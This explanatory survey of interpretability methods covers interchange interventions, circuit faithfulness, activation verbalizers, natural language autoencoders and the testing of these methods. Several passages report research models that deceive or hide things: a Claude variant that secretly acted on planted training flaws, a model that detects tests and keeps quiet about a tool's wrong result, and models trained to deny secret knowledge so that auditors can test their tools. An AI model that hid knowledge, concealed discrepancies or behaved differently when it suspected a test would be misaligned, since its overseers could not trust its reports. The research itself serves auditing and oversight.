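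A value like the carry may be spread over many units, each of which also does other things. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore rotates the axes of the activation space so that a few of the new axes hold the value, swaps the numbers on only those axes, and then rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation so that as many swaps as possible give the claimed result. The other methods in the benchmark choose from ready-made pieces, such as single units or SAE features. The table gives the average IIA over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

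| What the swap replaces | Position of the right answer, simple multiple choice | Position of the right answer, school science questions | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 77% | 74% | 75% | 54% |
| Selected single units | 66% | 69% | 68% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 58% | 55% | 64% | 38% |
| All activations at that place | 46% | 47% | 53% | 35% |

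DAS did best, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because it is the only method that uses the claim being tested to find its directions. SAE features did no better than single units, although researchers train SAEs because single units mix several concepts. This result is evidence against using SAEs to locate a value that someone has already named. It is weaker evidence against using them to search for unnamed concepts, as Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend.

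A swap that did nothing would match the prediction for the carry about 25% of the time. Half of the pairs were random, and in about half of these the carry was the same in both problems, so the claim predicted no change. In the other half of the pairs, the claim always predicted a change. Llama's best layer reached 65%, which Mueller and colleagues considered only a faint sign of success, and they judged the results for a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, to be no better than chance. They suggest that these models may not compute a carry, or may store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

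### Circuit faithfulness

Interchange interventions usually test one value at a time. To explain a whole task, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that does the work. The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who explained how GPT-2 small performs the IOI task. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word of a text to another, out of the model's 144. They assessed it with three criteria:

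- Faithfulness: the circuit alone reproduces the network's performance on the task.
- Completeness: the circuit includes every component that the network uses for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit includes no component that the task does not need.

All three supported the explanation, according to Wang and colleagues, but they also pointed to gaps in it.

To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how well the network still does. Mueller and colleagues use this formula:

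faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full score − fully ablated score)

The full score comes from the intact network, and the fully ablated score comes from the network with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 3.0 for the intact network, 2.5 for the circuit and 0.5 with everything ablated, faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, meaning the circuit recovers 80% of the logit difference that the intact network adds over the fully ablated one.

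One can test completeness by removing the same component from the circuit and from the whole network. Suppose that removing a certain head lowers the circuit's score from 2.5 to 0.5, but the network's only from 3.0 to 2.9. Something outside the circuit must compensate for the missing head in the network, so the circuit is incomplete. One can test minimality by removing the circuit's components one at a time. A head whose removal lowers the score only from 2.5 to 2.49 probably does not belong in the circuit, unless another part of the circuit makes up for the loss.

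The faithfulness score depends on the ablation method. The invented figures below are for the same network and circuit, with only the replacement values changed.

| Measurement | Replace with averages | Replace with values from the same sentence with the names exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Circuit score | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Fully ablated score | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Faithfulness | 0.8 | 0.6 |

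The −3.0 occurs because a network with every component overwritten is in effect processing the other sentence, where the other name is right. The result also depends on the formula. Miller and colleagues report that the original IOI study simply divided the circuit's score by the full score, which would give 83% for the first column and 20% for the second.

### How much real scores depend on the test

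Miller and colleagues list six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make:

- how finely to divide the network into components
- whether to ablate a whole component or a single connection
- which value to put in its place
- whether to do this at every word or only at certain ones
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything else

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices about how to test a circuit. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues varied the choices on the IOI circuit and other published circuits, seemingly insignificant changes often made a large difference to the score.

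They conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. If researchers replace activations with their averages over IOI sentences, the averages still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. If they replace activations with zeros, the circuit also has to supply the information that a name should come next. A low score with zeros therefore doesn't mean that the circuit is an incorrect account of how the network chooses between the names.

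A circuit can score well on faithfulness partly because the same ablation was used to find it and to test it. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark supports this. They found circuits in GPT-2 small with one fast search method, varying only the ablation, and tested every circuit by replacing activations with those from a changed sentence. The error score, for which 0 is perfect, was 0.03 when the search had used the same ablation as the test, 0.29 when it had used averages, and 0.30 when it had used values optimised to do little harm to the model's performance. Random circuits scored 0.75. But on a model with a known circuit, searching with averages identified the true connections slightly better than searching with activations from a changed sentence (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73).

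Faithfulness is also ambiguous when some components make the network worse, because a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the network. If the circuit in the earlier example scored 3.5, its faithfulness would be (3.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 1.2. A value above 1 is good if the aim is to find the parts that help, but it is an error if the aim is to describe what the network does. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores, each of which combines circuits of many sizes. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, where higher is better. The second, the error score above, is the area between that curve and 1. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size would get 1.2 on the first score and an error of 0.2 on the second.

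Faithfulness scores also depend on the sentences used. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found on one version of the IOI task on other versions. In one set of results for GPT-2, with circuits that kept 5% of the connections, a circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on a version with letters scored 0.42 on the two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on them. These are poor circuits, so the figures may exaggerate how badly a good one would transfer. But they show that a circuit found for IOI may be specific to one sentence pattern.

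### Redundant pathways

Even a carefully chosen ablation can miss a component's role if the network has a substitute for it. Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, each work out the right name, and the output uses whichever signal is stronger. Both signals are worth 3.0:

| Ablated | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 |
| A | 3.0 |
| B | 3.0 |
| A and B | 0 |

If two parts of a network can each do a task, a researcher who ablates one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the network needs at least one of them. *Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Researchers also use the term "hydra effect" for cases where other parts of a network compensate for a part that was removed. Redundancy could explain why removing fifteen features had little effect on Munigety's model.

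Restoring a component can give a different impression from removing it. Munigety ran GPT-2 small on a corrupted sentence with other names, and replaced the output of a single head with its output from the original sentence. One head in the tenth of the model's twelve layers restored the whole logit difference (a recovery of 1.02, where 1 is complete), and two other heads also restored part of it. The recoveries of single components are therefore not shares of a total effect, since they can add up to more than 100%.

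Ablating components in combination would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Many search methods therefore score each component or connection separately, or approximate such a score. Mueller and colleagues found that measuring the exact effect of each connection gave the best circuit for IOI in GPT-2, with an error of 0.02. In Qwen-2.5, the same method had an error of 0.49, while several approximate methods had errors of 0.03 or less. They point out that the effects of ablating single connections may not predict the effect of ablating many at once, though they also used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow.

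### Different explanations that pass the same test

Redundancy can hide the right explanation, but a test can also accept too many explanations. For example, XOR is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "only A, or only B". The table shows the intermediate values each method would need.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | Only A | Only B | XOR |
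|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both procedures give the same outputs, so fidelity cannot distinguish them. Their intermediate values differ, so tests on the inside of the network might show which one the network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked whether such tests do, using networks trained on XOR and similar functions. The networks were small enough for a computer to list every circuit and a great many interpretations.

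One study examined a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computed XOR. For each possible circuit, the researchers deleted the rest of the network and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations, and found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

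They also started from a procedure and looked for places in the network that could hold its intermediate values. They tried only two procedures and found 159 distinct placements with a perfect IIA of 1, including at least one for each procedure. A researcher who had thought of only one procedure would have found a perfect score for it and no sign that another procedure scored equally well.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine a single value for it. Méloux and colleagues likewise call an explanation identifiable if only one passes the agreed test. More explanations passed in larger networks. As they increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly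 one labelled circuit.

These results come from toy networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs, which can rule out few explanations. A realistic task provides thousands of inputs. In one experiment, the number of valid explanations fell when the networks had to learn several functions at once (up to four), which suggests that more demanding tasks rule out more explanations. But larger networks also have far more parts to build rival explanations from. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

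### When the search does the network's work

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a more general version of the problem. In causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, an algorithm explains a network if there is a map between the two under which interventions have matching effects. DAS restricts the map to rotations and similar linear changes of axes, but the theory does not. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that suitable activations at each layer can produce any output.

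The proof works because a flexible enough map can carry out the claimed algorithm itself. Every input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input from them. When activations are swapped, the map can determine what the claimed algorithm would output and produce activations that lead the network to that output. The three-digit network would then score perfectly for "a + b first", "a + c first" and "b + c first", whichever of these sums it computes first, if any.

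Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps for the IOI task, using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released versions from earlier in training. The claimed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right name. With a powerful map, IIA reached 100% in models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The maps also matched the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training.

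With a linear map, IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a linear map intuitively more credible, but they could not justify the intuition formally, and its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. When the test used names that had not appeared in the map's training, the map failed and IIA was low. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn one that works on new cases. Checking IIA on new names or numbers is therefore a useful safeguard, although it can't show that a map that passes is the only one.

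Researchers had faced the same difficulty with probes. A large enough probe can learn to compute a property by itself, so its success doesn't show that the network computed it. Researchers tried limiting the size of probes, measuring what probes can memorise, and weighing accuracy against complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled how powerful a probe should be.

### Ways to narrow the choice

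One response is to allow only certain kinds of explanation, such as linear maps or small circuits. This can work well if the network fits the restriction. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a language model's activations really have the structure that an SAE imposes, in which the activations for any text are a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary of M, each standing for one feature. If the texts also cover the combinations of features richly enough, no other set of directions describes the activations exactly with a smaller K, and any set with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K of them for some texts. Under these assumptions, there is essentially one efficient way to break the activations down into features.

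The assumptions could be false, so Peng, Kleinberg and Garg derived predictions from them and tested those predictions on two large models that turn texts into lists of numbers. One prediction was that features in a small SAE would reappear in larger ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes tested, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The features were more stable than researchers had come to expect, but many still depended on the SAE's size or training texts. These results also concern only how a model represents a text, so a feature could appear in every SAE and still have no effect on the model's output.

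Simplicity doesn't always single out one explanation either. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, many circuits remained after they selected the smallest. They also question rejecting a completely different explanation just because it needs one more unit. If the network is redundant, preferring small circuits will favour a wrong answer, because the smallest working circuit will leave out the backup.

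Another response is to ask harder causal questions about the network. The source input (2, 4, 7) could separate three claims that (4, 5, 6) could not, and interchange interventions in general can distinguish more explanations than ablation. *Dead Salmons* recommends this approach for dealing with redundancy. Harder questions need more experiments, though, and if a backup pathway is active only in certain contexts, nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal reason for every part it leaves out. This is much stricter than showing that a chosen circuit can do the task alone.

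Some researchers take a pragmatic view and doubt that a single explanation is necessary. They consider an explanation good if it lets people predict or control the network, even if another would work equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that start from different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. They also describe a dispute about DAS, in which critics showed that swapping a learned direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the result may misrepresent how the network works. Defenders replied that the direction still lets people predict and change the network's behaviour.

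How convincing this reply is depends on what the extracted knowledge is for. Someone who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous advice may not care which of two mechanisms an intervention acts on, as long as it keeps working in new situations. But someone who hopes to learn from a network's intermediate concepts does care. If "a + b first" and "b + c first" pass the same tests, neither those tests nor the network's success at addition shows which sum it computes first. *Dead Salmons* advises researchers to report every explanation that passes instead of picking one. They could then look for what the explanations have in common. If every one includes a step that adds two of the digits, the evidence supports that step, even though it doesn't show which two.

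## Does a description in words come from the network or from the model that wrote it?

After researchers find a direction or a circuit, they still have to work out what it represents. A verbalizer skips this step by putting activations directly into words, but it can also add facts from its own training. Suppose a network processes the name Marie Curie, and the verbalizer describes the activations as "a physicist born in Warsaw". The activations may have encoded her birthplace, or they may have encoded only her name and the verbalizer supplied the rest.

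*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information about a model that someone can get by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting it. A description contains no privileged information if it only paraphrases the input text or if the verbalizer fills it in from its own training.

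### How verbalizers work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes activations for every token at every layer. A verbalizer takes some of these activations from the target network and processes them alongside a written prompt, as if they were part of its own input.

Patchscopes is the simplest method. The researcher writes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", overwrites one of the verbalizer's activations with one from the target, and lets the verbalizer continue the text. If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, the method needs no training, because both use the same internal format. Otherwise, the researcher first has to fit a map that translates the target's activations into the verbalizer's format.

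LatentQA-style tuning trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, using conversations for which the researchers already know the answers. For example, they instruct a model to talk like a pirate, save its activations during the conversation, and train the verbalizer to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations. In the version Li and colleagues tested, the verbalizer receives the activations of every token at one layer.

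Activation oracles are verbalizers with broader training of this kind. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples. Besides questions about instructions, these included yes-or-no questions (such as whether a film review is positive) and a task where the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. They insert a target activation v by adding it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

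h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for length. If h has length 5 and v has length 50, the formula shrinks v to length 5 before adding it, so activations from different layers are added at a similar strength.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't require questions. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that let the second model do this.

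### What a model can answer from the text alone

Li and colleagues began with a standard test of verbalizers called feature extraction, which is unrelated to SAE features. The target processes a text about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer must name a related fact, such as the currency. The other five categories were athletes' sports, athletes' positions, the countries that dishes come from, the companies behind products, and the constellations that stars belong to. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

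For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the question and the original text to the same language model, without any activations. The table shows average accuracy across the six categories.

| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA-style tuning | Activations of every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary prompting | The input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

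Neither verbalization method beat the input-only baseline on average, even though Patchscopes made one attempt for every layer of the verbalizer and was scored as correct if any attempt was right. Results varied by category. With Llama, the tuned verbalizer did better than the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse on the origins of dishes (0.45 against 0.58).

The verbalizers must have gotten the subject from the activations, because they never received the input text. But a verbalizer could recover the words "United States" from the activations and then produce "dollar" from its own weights. The test can't distinguish this from a description of information encoded in the target.

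Li and colleagues checked whether activations contain enough of the text for this to work. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from activations, and applied it to activations from layer 15 of Llama. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. Its accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six categories, the same as the tuned verbalizer's. When they used the activation of only one token, the rebuilt texts were less accurate, and the best average accuracy on the questions was about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem a text-inversion confound and lists it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

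### When the two models know different things

A more informative test uses facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer has not. Li and colleagues invented a set of people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They wrote biographies and interviews about these people and trained target models, but not the verbalizers, on them. They used three versions of the data, and the table gives the accuracy for country of origin with Llama.

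| Facts the target learned | Input text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA-style tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the person's name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| The same attributes, shuffled among the people | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made-up names and made-up attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The tuned verbalizer could have reached 0.72 by guessing, because a name often suggests a country. Li and colleagues think it beat the baseline because it had learned to answer briefly, while ordinary prompting produced long replies that ran past the 20-token limit. After the shuffle, names no longer suggested the right country, and accuracy fell to 0.03. When the tuned verbalizer received activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original pairings better than the shuffled ones, so it was mostly inferring countries from the names. With made-up attributes,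 both methods scored zero on all six questions, although Li and colleagues had confirmed that the target model learned those facts.

They also reversed the test by training the verbalizer on made-up facts that the target had never seen. A faithful verbalizer should get nothing right, but the tuned verbalizer's accuracy averaged 0.27 over the six attributes, and Patchscopes averaged 0.37. When both models had learned such facts, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35, so the verbalizers did about as well whether or not the target had learned them. This comparison is rough because, when both models had learned such facts, the test used people held out from training. Each attribute also had at most ten possible values, so a verbalizer that had learned only the list could score about 0.1 by guessing.

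A linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, which suggests that the activations contained little information about these people. If so, a faithful verbalizer would have had little to report, but these verbalizers still produced answers.

Li and colleagues tested two older verbalization methods on models with about 8 billion weights, and they don't conclude that verbalizers are useless. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report better results with activation oracles. Their oracles could sometimes recover facts, secret words and harmful tendencies that training had put into a target model, even though these appeared nowhere in the input and the oracles had never trained on activations from such altered models. Broader training therefore seems to help, but an oracle's training also affects what it leaves out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to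 Read*, found that an oracle can learn not to report a concept that a probe can still find inside the oracle.

### Reconstruction as a substitute for truth

Nobody knows what a given activation really encodes, so researchers have no correct description to train a verbalizer on. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains how its NLAs avoid this problem: they count a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the training loop:

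1. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target, receives one activation and writes a description of less than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, a shortened copy of the target, receives only the description and produces a list of numbers.
3. A program computes the squared distance between these numbers and the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small distances.

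They report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose four activations are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it. If the reconstruction of (1, 0) is (0.8, 0.6), its squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If the other three reconstructions have the same error, FVE is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6. Always guessing the mean would give an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

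The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Before the loop began, both parts had learned from summaries that another language model wrote from the text alone, without access to activations. This training alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. So a system trained only on descriptions of the input text could already reach about half of the final score.

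FVE is also a poor basis for comparing NLAs of different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of the five tests of how informative the descriptions were.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

FVE scores a description as a whole, and a false detail can help the reconstructor as much as a true one. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the input text was about Korean historical records, and the NLA's description named the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the text did not mention. Suppose, with invented figures, that "a text about history" gives a squared error of 0.6 and "a text that cites the Joseon annals" gives 0.4. Training will favour the description with the annals, because the name points the reconstructor to the right country and period.

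Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on whether any single claim in a description is true. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, but they judged the check weak because the results varied so much from text to text.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes between identifying an activation and telling true descriptions of it from false ones. In tests on one published NLA, a program used the reconstructor to choose which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. When the alternative described a different conversation, the program chose the right description in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose the original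 only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

A weakness of the experiment is that Denamganaï assumed the NLA's own description was true. NLA descriptions often contain false claims, so some pairs may have compared one flawed account with another. The experiment did make it less likely that the two halves of the NLA, which train together, had developed a private code in which words no longer have their usual meaning. When an unrelated language model reworded the descriptions, the reconstructions barely changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found little loss when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French.

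Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. In the example with four activations, suppose a description correctly narrows the choice to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Their average is still (0, 0), so a reconstructor that must give a single answer does no better than it would without the description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proposes Flow-NLA, a variant in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description helps because it rules out (0, 1).

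### Checking each claim against the source

A confabulation is a specific statement by a verbalizer that the activations do not support. Since nobody can look up what activations support, researchers usually check a description against the text that the target was processing. Lek and colleagues did this with a language model as the judge:

1. The judge receives the description and the source text up to the point where the activation was taken.
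2. It splits the description into separate claims.
3. It labels each claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or unsupported. For the first two labels it has to quote the exact passage that justifies the verdict.

The main score is the share of claims that are contradicted or unsupported. A description with two supported claims, one contradicted claim and seven unsupported claims scores 80%. Lek and colleagues also measured how much of the description these claims take up. To test whether the descriptions were still informative, they asked a language model to read only the description and pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. The table gives their results for four NLAs that Anthropic had released.

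| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description | Right continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

A description can be mostly wrong and still informative. According to the source text in one of their examples, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, and then offered two other names. All three were wrong, but anyone who read the description would know that the text was about a person's real name.

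Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens as well. They call the rate of false claims substantial.

The two studies differ on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that the rate rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and different judges, so both findings could be right.

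Changes to the training can reduce the problem. In the three models that Lek and colleagues tested, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the descriptions stayed about as informative. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate when used briefly at the end of training. When used throughout, it made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong.

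Some of the claims counted as unsupported in these percentages may be true of the network. Suppose a model internally represents a conversation as a likely test, and a verbalizer correctly reports this. If nothing in the conversation mentions a test, the judge will label the claim unsupported. Privileged information is by definition not available from the text, so this method can't confirm the claims that would make a verbalizer most valuable. It can still show how far to trust a verbalizer in general, because one that makes up checkable details such as names may also make up claims about the model's internal state that researchers have no way to check.

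### Controls for a verbal extraction

Anyone who presents a verbalizer's output as extracted knowledge therefore needs to compare it with an input-only baseline, run a test in which the verbalizer itself lacks the knowledge, and check the individual claims.

The result of an input-only baseline depends on how capable the model reading the input is. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to name the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and for almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. This suggests that the NLA extracted information that Qwen could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the document alone. The NLA is therefore useful here for learning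 what Qwen represents, but giving the document to Opus is a better way to find out the author's age group. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested counterfactual simulation by having language models predict whether editing a prompt would change another model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. Some predictors received only the transcript, as an input-only baseline, and others could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that one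 caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

It is harder to test a verbalizer that lacks the knowledge, because verbalizers usually start as copies of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA on a version of Claude that had learned from made-up documents about flaws in AI training and then secretly acted on those flaws. With the NLA's help, an automated investigator could discover the cause of this behavior without access to the documents. But the NLA had started as a copy of that model, so, as the paper points out, its weights also contained traces of the documents. The knowledge still came from the target's training, which is enough for an investigator who wants to know what a model has learned. But the NLA's description is weaker evidence that the activation under study contained that knowledge.

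Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs to which the target and the verbalizer respond differently. If the verbalizer changes its answer to match the target when it receives the target's activations, it is probably using them. A researcher could also give the same verbalizer activations from an earlier version of the target that had not yet learned the fact in the description. If the description doesn't change, the fact probably came from the verbalizer.

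Claims about what a model suspects or plans need a different check, since the source text can't settle them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, and counted how often an NLA's descriptions indicated that it did. The rate was higher on real tests than in ordinary use, and tended to fall when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. A reader could have noticed both differences from the text, without any activations. In a third experiment, they left the prompts alone and changed the model's activations. The rate rose when they added a "this is a test" direction and fell when they subtracted it, on all six sets of prompts they tried. This result is harder to explain by the text. The model's replies may have changed too, so the text could still be part of the explanation, but the effect also appeared on prompts where the model never mentioned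 a test.

### Descriptions as leads

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes and repeated claims, rather than believing each sentence, and then testing the resulting ideas by other methods. An unreliable source of ideas can still save time if testing an idea is much easier than thinking of it.

Their best example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user's message contained any plausible hint of it. This led the team to suspect faulty training data in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The conclusion rests on these examples, so it holds even if many sentences in the descriptions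 were false.

In another case, they gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An analysis of how SAE features affected the output supported this.

A description can also suggest an experiment. When the model was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half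 the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd. But it provides causal evidence that the activation contained a plan for the rhyme, which the description alone could not provide.

Case studies like these show that some leads were good, but not how many others wasted the team's time. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that the tools' output sometimes improved a prediction, but that misleading or unhelpful output cancelled out the gains. Leads are therefore more useful when they are easy to test. The team could search the training data for mistranslated examples, but a claim about a disease that doctors don't yet understand might take years to test.

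## How can the measures themselves be tested?

Most extraction methods return a result whether or not there is anything to find. The verbalizers in the previous section, for example, produced answers about invented people even when the target model had never learned about them. To learn how far to trust a method, researchers test it on networks where they already know the right result. They can plant a piece of knowledge in a network and see whether the method finds it, or use a null model, which lacks the knowledge, and see whether the method reports something anyway.

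Both kinds of test are necessary because one reveals missed secrets and the other reveals false alarms. Suppose we test a method on 100 networks with a planted secret and 100 without one. If it reports a secret in all 200, it finds every planted secret but is useless for telling which networks have one. Doctors evaluate blood tests the same way, on people with and without the disease.

### Planting a secret

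The "quirky" language models of 2023 were an early example of planted knowledge. They learned to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name Bob, so researchers could check whether a probe still found the right answer in the activations.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it:

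- The word models learned to give hints about one word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without ever writing it. They trained on 300 conversations of hints and guesses, which never contained the word itself.
- The gender models learned from 500 questions and answers in which the reply always suited a woman, or always suited a man. For example, a question about daily iron intake got the recommended figure for women. The data hardly ever needed to mention the user's gender, so the models had to infer it.
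- The instruction model received an ordinary question together with a second instruction in code, such as to reply in Polish. It learned to follow the coded instruction from about 43,000 examples.

Cywiński and colleagues used additional examples to train each model to refuse questions about its secret. They then checked that the models had learned the secrets. For instance, they asked the word models to hint at any word they liked, and the hints pointed to the secret word. All three kinds of model did about as well on such checks as an ordinary model with the secret written in its prompt. Without these checks, a failed extraction could mean that the training had not planted the secret.

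A smaller language model acted as an auditor. In each trial it received one question, the audited model's reply and the output of an extraction method, and tried to guess the secret. It was told in advance what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess for the word or the gender and five for the coded instruction, where another language model rated how close the best guess came. For the baseline, the auditor received only the question and the reply.

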